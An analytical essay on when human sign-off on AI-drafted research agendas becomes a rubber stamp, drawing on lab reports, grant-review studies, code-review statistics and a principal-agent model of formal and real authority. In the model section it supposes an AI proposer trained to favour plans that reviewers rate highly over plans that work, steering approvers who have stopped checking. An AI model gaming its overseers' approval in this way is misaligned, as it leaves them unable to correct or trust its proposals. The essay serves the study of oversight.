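# How human approval of AI-proposed research agendas turns into rubber-stamping

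## Who sets research agendas now that AI proposes them

A research agenda is a choice of which questions to pursue, in what order, and with what money, staff and computing power. People used to write research agendas as well as approve them. AI systems now draft parts of them, from single hypotheses to plans for whole series of experiments, and the laboratories that build these systems say that people still decide what goes ahead. That assurance matters only if those people could refuse. If they would approve a bad proposal as readily as a good one, their approval is a rubber stamp, and the AI system has in effect set the agenda.

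An agenda is broader than a task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far AI now helps to develop AI, illustrates the difference by describing how staff gain responsibility. A new employee is asked to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Only they are setting an agenda, and choosing one project means giving up others, because chips used for a month on one training run are unavailable for another.

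### Who approves, and what approval should add

The approver is the person or committee whose consent a proposal formally needs. In a university group, this is usually the principal investigator, the scientist who heads the group and answers for its grants. In a company, it is the research leadership, which allocates staff and computing power. At public funders and foundations, panels of outside scientists score the applications, and an official usually makes the awards on their advice. After a panel approves a five-year programme, the principal investigator approves hundreds of smaller choices within it, most of which the panel never sees.

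People have always approved research ideas that were not their own. Doctoral students bring plans to their supervisors, and grant panels review other people's proposals. A laboratory can therefore keep control of its agenda when another person or a machine writes the first draft, as long as the approver contributes something the draft lacks.

A human approver can contribute information, comparison and what researchers call taste. A laboratory head may know that a rival group is about to publish, that the only technician who can run the instrument is leaving, or that a similar experiment failed six years ago and nobody wrote it up. A proposal makes the case for one project, and the approver has to compare it with everything else the same money could fund. Anthropic uses "taste" to mean a sense of what is worth working on, which findings to believe and when to give up on a method, and counts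 it among the things that people, for now, still do better than its models. These contributions have no effect unless the approver can reject a proposal and is accountable for approving it.

### How far AI has come into the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the work of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) into six phases, which it takes from the research group Epoch AI. *Decide* covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. *Design* covers research ideas and engineering specifications. *Build* covers code and datasets, and *run* covers training and testing models and keeping the hardware running. *Analyze* covers experiments, models and outside work, and *communicate* covers findings, feedback, status and decisions.

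Setting an agenda is mainly part of the deciding phase, and OpenAI says that "People still set our research priorities". It says people also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its measurements are consistent with this. OpenAI classified the tokens, or fragments of text, that its agents produced between January and August 2026. Output grew in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the total. The agents also needed steering. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

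Token counts are a poor guide to who sets direction, though, because training code runs to thousands of lines, while an instruction to drop one experiment and double the budget of another fits on a single line. Suggestions can also reach the agenda from a different phase of the work. If an agent analyzes a failed run and ends its write-up with three things to try, and the researcher tries the first, a classifier would probably file the exchange under analysis, even though the exchange settled what the group did next. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this, since people who judge which ideas to pursue need not have had the ideas. The measures OpenAI published alongside the statement cover agent hours, spending, experiments, success rates and interventions, but not the number of proposals that people turned down.

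The gap matters more because so much work is now delegated to agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. In November the company reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026) reported uneven results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. OpenAI still called humans central to AI development.

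OpenAI intends to change the current division of labour between people and AI. In September it said that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. The company therefore aims to automate deciding what to research, even if people would still approve the results.

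### A project in which agents designed every experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers can study this now as a stand-in for people supervising systems that outperform them, which people may one day have to do. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and researchers measure how far it surpasses the weak model.

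Scoring this takes two reference points. The floor, F, is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The ceiling, C, is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to a score S has recovered this share of the gap:

(S − F) / (C − F)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 64.6% would have recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reached 79.4% would have recovered 97%.

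Anthropic reports that two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered roughly 23%, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing what they found and trying again, for a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing costs. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people put in perhaps 80 hours in a working week, a tenth of the agents' total. The winning result also did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and Anthropic judged that humans' only meaningful role was setting the direction.

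People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In Epoch AI's terms, they kept the deciding phase and gave up design, along with most of what follows from it. Once they had defined success as a number, they could rank the agents' ideas by score without judging which were more promising, so even a supervisor with no opinion about any single experiment could have told good work from bad.

Most agendas have no such number. A laboratory deciding whether to spend next year on supervision methods or something else may need years to learn whether it chose well, and it never sees how the alternative would have turned out. The project is good evidence that agents can reach a goal that somebody else has set and can measure. It is much weaker evidence that they can choose goals well, and Anthropic itself says that large gaps between Claude and skilled people persist there. The company does not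 expect those gaps to be permanent. It suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, and it cites a test in which its newer models have become better at picking the next step in a stalled investigation.

### When Claude "leads" and a person approves

By September 2026, Anthropic had said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" here means that Claude carries the work forward while a person supervises and approves it. The figure accompanies measures that the company proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do, and how the company divides its computing power.

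For about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, then, a person's part in the decision is largely to supervise and consent. The percentage doesn't measure how hard that consent is to get, since it would be the same whether supervisors sent back half of the work or none. For a year, Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Better work would produce that trend, and Anthropic's success rates suggest that the work has improved, but less careful checking would produce it too.

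Larger samples of ordinary use show a similar division of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did for each instruction. But these were coding sessions of every sort, and planning a session is a much smaller task than planning a year of research. The person who types an instruction also may not have come up with the plan. Anthropic's employees, working with capable models, now generate many more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

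### What scientists say they want to keep

AI companies study work in which experiments are quick and a computer can score many of the results. Other sciences are slower and their results are harder to score, but they are using the same tools. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, examines what working scientists would and would not hand over. Ai2 staff interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences.

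Many of the scientists Ai2 interviewed were glad to delegate time-consuming parts of research, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and repetitive administration. They hoped to use the saved time for fieldwork, mentoring and developing new ideas. This matches the split between *how* and *what* in Anthropic's coding data, with scientists keeping the thinking that feeds an agenda. They also wanted control, and Ai2 concluded from the interviews that scientists should help decide which research tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how they are evaluated.

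Ai2 sorted the interviewees' conditions for trusting an agent into five dimensions: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several of these matter directly when a scientist approves a proposal. Interviewees worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, which will make a research plan look better supported than it is. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, which is hard to learn from a finished document. Ai2 uses "accountability" to mean who verifies AI-assisted findings and stands behind them.

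Some interviewees also asked how AI would affect scientists themselves. An early-career biologist was deliberately limiting their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing in getting it. Interviewees were split between excitement and existential concern about the future of human scientists.

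A sample of seventeen people from a network that Ai2 built through earlier surveys cannot show how common these views are. The participants also described what they want, which may differ from what they will do when they are busy and have a well-written plan in front of them. Still, they asked to see how the agent got to its answer and to have a say in what it does in the first place, rather than only sign off at the end.

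The phrase "people decide" covers both a group that picks its own problem, writes its own measure of success and lets agents search for a solution, and a manager who receives a ranked list of projects from an agent, reads its case for the top one and agrees. People in the manager's position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experimenters have studied this bias mostly in narrow tasks with a known right answer, but an agenda has no known right answer when someone approves it. These studies therefore leave open how much people are deciding when an AI writes the proposals they approve.

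## How to tell a real approval from a nominal one

An approval is nominal, or a rubber stamp, if the approver would have given it whether or not the proposal was good. It is substantive if it depends on the proposal's merits and comes from someone able to refuse. Haste and a lack of refusals are grounds for suspicion, but neither is part of the definition, because an approver can also spend an afternoon reading a proposal they were always going to sign.

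A proposal is good if, when someone has to decide on it, it is worth the money, staff and computing power it would use, compared with other uses of them. Good research often fails, so a well-designed test of a plausible idea is still a good proposal even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is how much more often an approver accepts good proposals than bad ones. As a number, it is a ratio:

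(chance of approving a good proposal) / (chance of approving a bad proposal)

If the ratio is 1, the approver signs good and bad proposals at the same rate, so the signature carries no information about quality. Doctors use the same measure, called the positive likelihood ratio, for diagnostic tests. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* notes that a test with a ratio of 1 is uninformative, and that the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is. Because the ratio likewise does not depend on how common good proposals are, it is more useful than an approval rate, which can rise simply because better proposals arrive.

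Suppose two reviewers receive the same 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. Reviewer A judges each one and approves 76 of the good proposals and 6 of the bad. Reviewer B approves 82 proposals at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved, out of 80 | 76 (95%) | 65.6 (82%) |
| Bad proposals approved, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 16.4 (82%) |
| Total approved | 82 | 82 |
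| Discrimination | 3.2 | 1 |
| Share of approved proposals that are good | 93% | 80% |

Before review, the odds that a proposal is good are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A's approval raises those odds by a factor of about 3.2, to nearly 13 to 1, or the 93% in the table. B's approval leaves them at 4 to 1. Both reviewers reject 18 proposals, so they look equally strict by approval rate alone, but 14 of A's rejections are bad proposals, while about 14 of B's are good ones.

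The ratio can also mislead. An approver who accepts 10% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones scores 10, far above A, but blocks nine of every ten good projects. Judging an approver therefore requires both rates as well as the ratio. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology concerned with picking out signals from noise, similarly treats a person's ability to tell good from bad separately from their general readiness to say yes.

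Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied that theory to people who take advice from AI. They combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When people first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of all these disagreements and about 73% of those where the person switched, so a switch was only weak evidence that the AI was right.

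This evidence applies only partly to research agendas. The tasks had known answers, and the people in these comparisons had their own answers, which they tended to keep even though the AI was more often right. Someone approving an AI-drafted agenda may have no earlier answer of their own.

### What an approval rate can hide

Press reports often say that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, approves more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied in the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that this figure covered only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week earlier. A staff attorney at the court then questions the government and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses, and a judge indicates what he or she is likely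 to do. The government can then amend the application or drop it. Walton found that over three months in 2013, the court's inquiry or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

The gap between the two ways of counting has persisted. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. The courts' administrative office counted 257 proposed applications, for physical searches as well as electronic surveillance. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. It therefore changed or refused 39% of proposed applications, but its review looks like a formality if only final applications are counted.

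Those figures show that a near-perfect approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but they don't show that the court is good at telling flawed applications from sound ones. Outsiders can't check whether the applications it changed were the flawed ones. Walton conceded that it can be a judgment call whether a change is "substantial" and whether the court alone caused it.

A higher rejection rate doesn't show that approvals are real either, because a reviewer who rejects half of all proposals by tossing a coin has a ratio of 1, just as B does. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking human supervision of AI through rejection and correction rates, the reasons people give and the time they spend. It also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and that someone has to look at individual cases as well.

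US research funding now has a rule against rubber-stamping. The August 2025 executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025) puts senior appointees in charge of approving discretionary grants. According to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, the order tells them not to "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to the recommendations of others". They check that awards fit the law, agency priorities and the national interest. An appointee who overrules a scientific panel on those grounds is not rubber-stamping the panel's decisions. But if appointees are as likely to refuse strong science as weak science, their approval adds nothing to what the panel already knew about scientific merit. Testing whether an approver can tell good proposals from weak ones requires first defining what counts as good, and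 two honest reviewers can disagree about that.

### Hard cases

Some reviewers check the proposer's record instead of reading the proposals. Suppose one AI system produces good proposals 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each submits 100. A reviewer who approves everything from the better system and nothing from the other accepts 90 of the 140 good proposals and 10 of the 60 bad ones. This reviewer approves good proposals at 3.9 times the rate of bad ones, a higher ratio than A's, without reading any of them.

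Among proposals from the trusted system, though, the ratio is 1. Each of those approvals is nominal, and the substantive decision was to trust that system. Such deference can be sensible. Berger and colleagues found in their model that when an AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves results. But the trust stays substantive only if the reviewer keeps checking the system's track record and would withdraw approval if it worsened. The record also has to come from similar work. Success at two-hour coding tasks is weak evidence about a two-year research programme, and a laboratory that replaces its model every few months keeps starting a new record.

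A committee that receives only well-screened proposals is harder to classify. At the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an advisory council must recommend an application before the institute can fund it. Yet NIAID's *Second-Level Review*, a guide for applicants, calls this stage "a small step" for anyone who has received a fundable score from peer reviewers. An archived version of the guide adds that the council looks at potential barriers to funding and does not carry out a second scientific review. On scientific merit, then, the council's consent is close to nominal by design. This does no harm unless someone mistakenly counts the council as a scientific check in addition to peer review.

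If screening removes every bad proposal before the committee sees it, the share of bad proposals the committee catches can't be calculated. Its record would look the same whether its review was excellent or useless. Credit for the results belongs to whoever did the screening. At the surveillance court, that was the court's own staff. At a laboratory where one AI system drafts proposals and another filters them, it would be the filtering AI.

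Other reviewers see the flaw and sign anyway, because they would lose their jobs if they refused or because the work has already started. Such a reviewer's private notes might distinguish sound agendas from flawed ones very well, even though the signatures have a ratio of 1. The reviewer has formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, counts someone as a human overseer only if they are both prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. Training won't help a reviewer who already sees the problem, so it matters whether an institution's reviewers lack judgment or the power to act on it.

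A reviewer can also read everything and understand little. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that Anthropic's category of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it. They conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is "meaningless". They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes they have "no idea" what they've been up to anymore.

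A reviewer who doesn't follow the science can still notice that a budget doesn't add up or that a control group is missing, so their approval carries some information if good proposals have fewer such faults. But they will miss a flaw in the reasoning of a well-presented proposal. Reading more carefully doesn't help when the material needed to check the work is missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that an idea was new, though this figure is less reliable than the one for code because the raters agreed less about it.

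### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

How much does an approver have to understand? Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, in their account, people can still approve actions but no longer have the understanding to govern them, and oversight is empty. The minimum differs between fields, between roles and between ways of using AI. It must be enough to support three abilities:

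- Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an AI's output, beyond asking whether it sounds right.
- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning, with its assumptions and trade-offs, when the system fails or misleads.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognize that evidence is missing or the risk too high, and to stop or call for help.

Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one ability cannot make up for losing another. Their examples come from software engineering, healthcare and education. For someone approving a research agenda, verification might mean noticing that the pilot data do not support the main claim. Reconstruction might mean explaining, without asking the AI, why this project should come before the others. Someone with boundary awareness would see that the evidence was too weak to justify a year of computing power.

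The threshold is about what a person can do, while discrimination is about what they actually do. Lin and colleagues make this distinction when they separate their idea from automation bias. A person may often defer to an AI and still be above the threshold, because they could take over if they had to. Another may rarely defer today yet be drifting below it. So an approver above the threshold can still be a rubber stamp if they sign without looking, and one below it may do well enough on routine proposals, whose faults are familiar.

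Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of wearing away. While the AI works, it makes up for what people no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. The people in charge then have to work out which assumption failed, which is the skill they have lost. More reliable AI does not remove the problem in this account, since rarer failures give people less practice.

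Lin and colleagues offer no data for this argument. They provide no scale of understanding and no score at which oversight becomes empty. They suggest tests, such as having engineers diagnose planted bugs without AI help, but report no results. They leave to future research which abilities decline under which kinds of automation, and they don't show that the decline includes a sudden drop. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), another theoretical paper, proposes a similar "surrender threshold" and at least says what would refute it. If people's unaided performance fell in a straight line as they delegated more, there would be no threshold, while a sudden drop would support the idea and show where the threshold lies. The test has to follow individuals, because averaging people whose performance drops suddenly at different points could produce a smooth curve.

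If real approval requires a fixed minimum of understanding, an institution could find that minimum, test its approvers against it and not worry much about losses above it. If there is no such minimum, any pass mark is a convention, and every loss of understanding makes the approver a little worse at telling good proposals from bad. Bodkin and colleagues accept the general principle but note that Lin and colleagues specify neither how to apply it to the most advanced AI systems nor an audit that could halt work.

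### Why research merit is hard to score

Reviewer A's and reviewer B's discrimination was easy to calculate because the example specified which proposals were good. A real laboratory can eventually score the projects it approved, but not the ones it rejected.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out how that person would have behaved if released. Similarly, in research, *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) cites Simon Wessely's point that rejected grant proposals often represent studies that will never be done. Of the projects A approved, 93% were good. A reviewer who signed everything from a proposer whose ideas were good 93% of the time would show the same result,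 and no study of the approved projects could distinguish that reviewer from A.

Results also take years to appear. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) measured the output over eight years of 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications to one research programme, and found that review scores correlated moderately with later citations. Larger studies have been less encouraging. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analyzed 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had scored in the best 20%, and found that the scores were a poor guide to which would be productive. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which reviewers' rankings scored 0.52 at distinguishing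 grants that produced a highly cited paper from those that didn't, where a coin toss scores 0.5.

This evidence doesn't show that grant panels are rubber stamps, because it covers only funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, looked at 39,337 NIH applications, of which 17.4% won funding, mostly those with the best scores. A panel might be excellent at rejecting weak proposals but unable to rank the strong ones, and a study of funded projects would reveal only the inability to rank. Lindner and Nakamura also found that funded projects differed from the applications reviewers had scored, and differed more as the scores got worse, so the citations measured a different plan from the one the reviewers had judged.

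Even so, reviewers struggle near the cut-off. Wang describes an Australian study that simulated drawing different reviewers for the same competition and found that 59% of the 620 winning applications would sometimes have lost. A conscientious reviewer can thus have a ratio not far above 1, so a low ratio is not evidence of laziness.

Rejected work occasionally gets done anyway. From 2009, stimulus money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that met the normal standard, although the study did not establish that the two groups were equal. Wang's own study follows 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which other researchers later cited. Choosing among them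 by the reviewers' average score picked out better-cited papers than a lottery would have, so the scores were informative even among rejected papers. But citations are a rough proxy for merit, Wang could trace them for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and the reviewers were judging finished work, whereas an approver of a research agenda has to judge work that hasn't been done yet.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided selective labels by having people carry out ideas that nobody had selected for merit. They randomly assigned one natural language processing idea to each of 43 researchers. An AI system wrote 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project, and other experts scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 6.0 out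 of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ones still scored 4.8. Most scores from before the work were only weakly correlated with those from after it, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the AI's ideas.

The AI system was built on a 2024 model, so the drop is poor evidence about what current systems propose. The weak correlation is more relevant because it concerns how well experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it, though some of that weakness is noise, since there were only 43 projects and reviewers' scores vary. The projects also lasted only three months, in a field where experiments are cheap. With a longer agenda, a laboratory could take years to learn how well its approvers choose, unless it plants proposals with known flaws among the real ones.

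## Too little time and too little reason to check

Even an approver with excellent judgment needs time to use it. A laboratory might have eight reviewers who each set aside ten hours a month for proposals, 80 hours in all. A serious reading takes six person-hours, because two people have to read the plan and the work it builds on, then argue about whether the money would do more good elsewhere. At that rate the group can judge 13 proposals a month. If 200 arrive, each gets 24 person-minutes, which is enough to read the summary and glance at the budget.

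Suppose the group picks at random the 13 proposals it has time to read properly, and approves 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, as reviewer A did in the earlier example. If it then approves the other 187 unread, it approves 99.7% of good proposals and 95.5% of bad ones overall, and its discrimination, the ratio of those two rates, falls from 3.2 to 1.04. If it rejects the 187 instead, the ratio stays at 3.2, but the group rejects about 94% of good proposals. Reading all 200 properly would take 1,200 hours a month, or 150 hours per reviewer, which is nearly a full-time job. A limit on the number of applications, which some funders set, would shorten the queue.

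Published figures show the load on real approvers only indirectly. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, so a researcher who spent a quarter of the day checking their work would have to cover more than 12 hours of it in each hour of checking. But agent-hours don't measure proposals, since an agent can watch a training run all night without suggesting anything. The number of experiments is a better sign of how many choices people face. OpenAI counted more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began tracking them in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown. Attendance also fell at the office hours where several of its teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI treats this as a bottleneck easing, but it may also mean that people outside a project have fewer chances to hear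 what it is for.

The gap between proposing and testing is wider in laboratory sciences. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a "validation bottleneck" in which agents make ideas abundant and fairly cheap, while testing them stays slow and costly. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team took nearly ten years to explain how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he put the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with his team's unpublished one at the top. To test a new explanation, researchers still have to wait for cell lines to grow and reactions to finish.

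Approval matters more when lab testing is slow, because a month spent on one hypothesis is a month taken from the others. Approvers then have the least time per proposal when choosing well matters most. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist work, points out that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and that catching it can take deep expertise. A reviewer with 24 minutes may never reach page 10. Reviewers could also once treat polished writing as some sign of a careful applicant, but Google DeepMind cites two professors, James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, for the view that it no longer separates strong work from weak. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which gives its panels something to judge besides the writing but takes more of their time.

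Google DeepMind builds these agents and wants public money for automated laboratories, so it has reasons to describe validation as the obstacle. Mathematics is a useful test of that claim because a computer can verify a formal proof almost at once. Even so, Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing agent, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. After a computer confirms that a theorem is true, people still have to absorb it and decide which question to take up next.

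### What happened to code review

The best measurements of how reviewers respond when output grows come from software. In open-source projects, another person usually reviews a programmer's change before it joins the shared code, often commenting on particular lines. Bodkin and colleagues counted these reviews in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organizations that do AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with October 2025 through June 2026.

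Over that time the median regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. By the end, 17% of changes showed traces of an AI tool, a minimum because many tools leave no trace. About 80% of changes with no detected AI use still got a formal review from someone other than the author, about the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with AI traces.

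In the monthly counts in the paper's appendix, the decline looks more like a shortage of time than indifference. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026 where there was no sign of AI, and about 770 where there was. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers across the whole sample wrote about twice as many comments a month as before, but on nearly five times as many lines. Part of that growth comes from projects that became active during the period, but comments per line fell by similar amounts in the 332 repositories that were busy throughout.

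Volume seems to matter more than whether AI wrote the change. Reviewers looked at AI-assisted changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. The least-reviewed accounts were 42 "fleet operators" that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about a fifth in June 2026. In projects that were busy throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from projects newer to the sample.

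Comments are a rough measure of attention. The line counts include generated files and copied code, which nobody needs to discuss. The comment counts leave out written summaries and remarks by AI reviewers, who may have taken over the routine complaints. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention. They warn that the figure doesn't prove whether understanding is good or poor, whether it falls or holds steady, and that public projects differ from the work inside leading laboratories.

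All of this evidence concerns code, which is easier to check than an agenda. A code reviewer has a finished object that a computer can test, so a reviewer who says little may be relying sensibly on the tests. Nobody can test a research plan that way. But a laboratory approves far fewer agendas than code changes and may give each one much more time. We can't tell from the code data which difference matters more. The data do suggest that the share of proposals formally reviewed is a poor indicator of scrutiny, since that share hardly changed for code while reviewers gave the changes less attention.

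Some organizations no longer plan to read everything. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. At its third step, where Cherny placed Anthropic in July 2026, people rely on automatic reviews and control of what goes into the agents, and step in only for exceptions. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of reading time if the exceptions are the cases that need a person, but the automatic reviews determine which cases count as exceptions.

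### Why a sensible approver checks less

Whether a reviewer spends a spare hour on a proposal or on their own work depends partly on what a closer reading is likely to turn up. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models that choice for pairs such as a chief executive and a division manager, or a thesis adviser and a student. A principal has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the candidates and recommends one. The principal can investigate too, but doing so takes effort. A principal who finds out which project is best chooses it, whatever the agent recommended. One who doesn't find out accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly among the alternatives would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is rational.

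Now let the approver be the principal and an AI system the agent. E is the chance that the approver's own checking reveals the best project, and e is the chance that the proposer knows what the projects are worth. The best project is worth 1 to the approver. The project the proposer prefers is worth α on average, so α measures congruence, the match between the proposer's preferences and what the approver would want if fully informed. An AI system doesn't need wishes of its own for α to be low. It is enough that training has rewarded it for plans that reviewers rate highly, if those differ from plans that work. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of checking general. With the simple cost E²/2, which makes each extra bit of certainty dearer than the last, the approver's expected payoff is:

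E + (1 − E)αe − E²/2

The first term covers the cases where the approver finds the best project, and the second covers those where the approver doesn't but the proposer has something to recommend. A little more checking gains 1 − αe, which is the value of the best project minus what the recommendation would have brought anyway. It costs E. The payoff is highest where the two are equal:

E = 1 − αe

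With α at 0.9 and a proposer who knows the projects' worth half the time, the approver's best effort is 0.55. If the proposer improves until it knows 95% of the time, the best effort drops to 0.145. This drop is rational rather than lazy, and the approver's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87 because good recommendations replace much of the effort of checking. But the approver now accepts a recommendation without knowing whether it is the best one in 81% of decisions, up from 23%. The approver keeps formal authority, but the proposer has real authority in most decisions.

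This is fine as long as the approver is right about α. The table gives the payoffs for an approver who believes α is 0.9.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort the approver chooses | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Payoff if α is 0.9, as believed | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Payoff if α is really 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Payoff at α = 0.3 with proper checking | 0.51 | 0.54 |

An approver who misplaces trust loses about 0.04 when the proposer has modest ability and 0.16 when it is very able, because the loss grows with the square of e. The third row is worrying because the mistaken approver ends up worse off as the proposer gets better at finding projects it prefers, while believing that things have improved a great deal.

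The approver may be slow to correct this mistake, because they learn about α mainly from the cases they check, and they now check few. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the same project is best for both sides. At α = 0.3 and the effort in the right-hand column, the approver would catch the proposer recommending the wrong project in roughly one decision in ten, which leaves a 36% chance of never catching it over ten decisions. Someone who approves hundreds of small experiments a year would soon discover the mistake, but a laboratory that approves one agenda a year could take a decade or more.

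The case for signing unread depends on the main model's assumption that a project that suits only the proposer is no worse for the approver than doing nothing. A research project can be worse than nothing if it uses up a year of a team's time or produces something dangerous. Suppose a wrong project does L times as much harm to the approver as a success does good. Signing unread is then worthwhile only while L is below α/(1 − α). If α is 0.9, the limit is 9, so a trusting approver would sign unless a mistake did more than nine times as much harm as a success does good. If α is 0.3, the limit is 0.43. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal facing harmful options can withhold consent until the agent has ruled them out, but only if the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, so a persuasive paragraph would not be enough.

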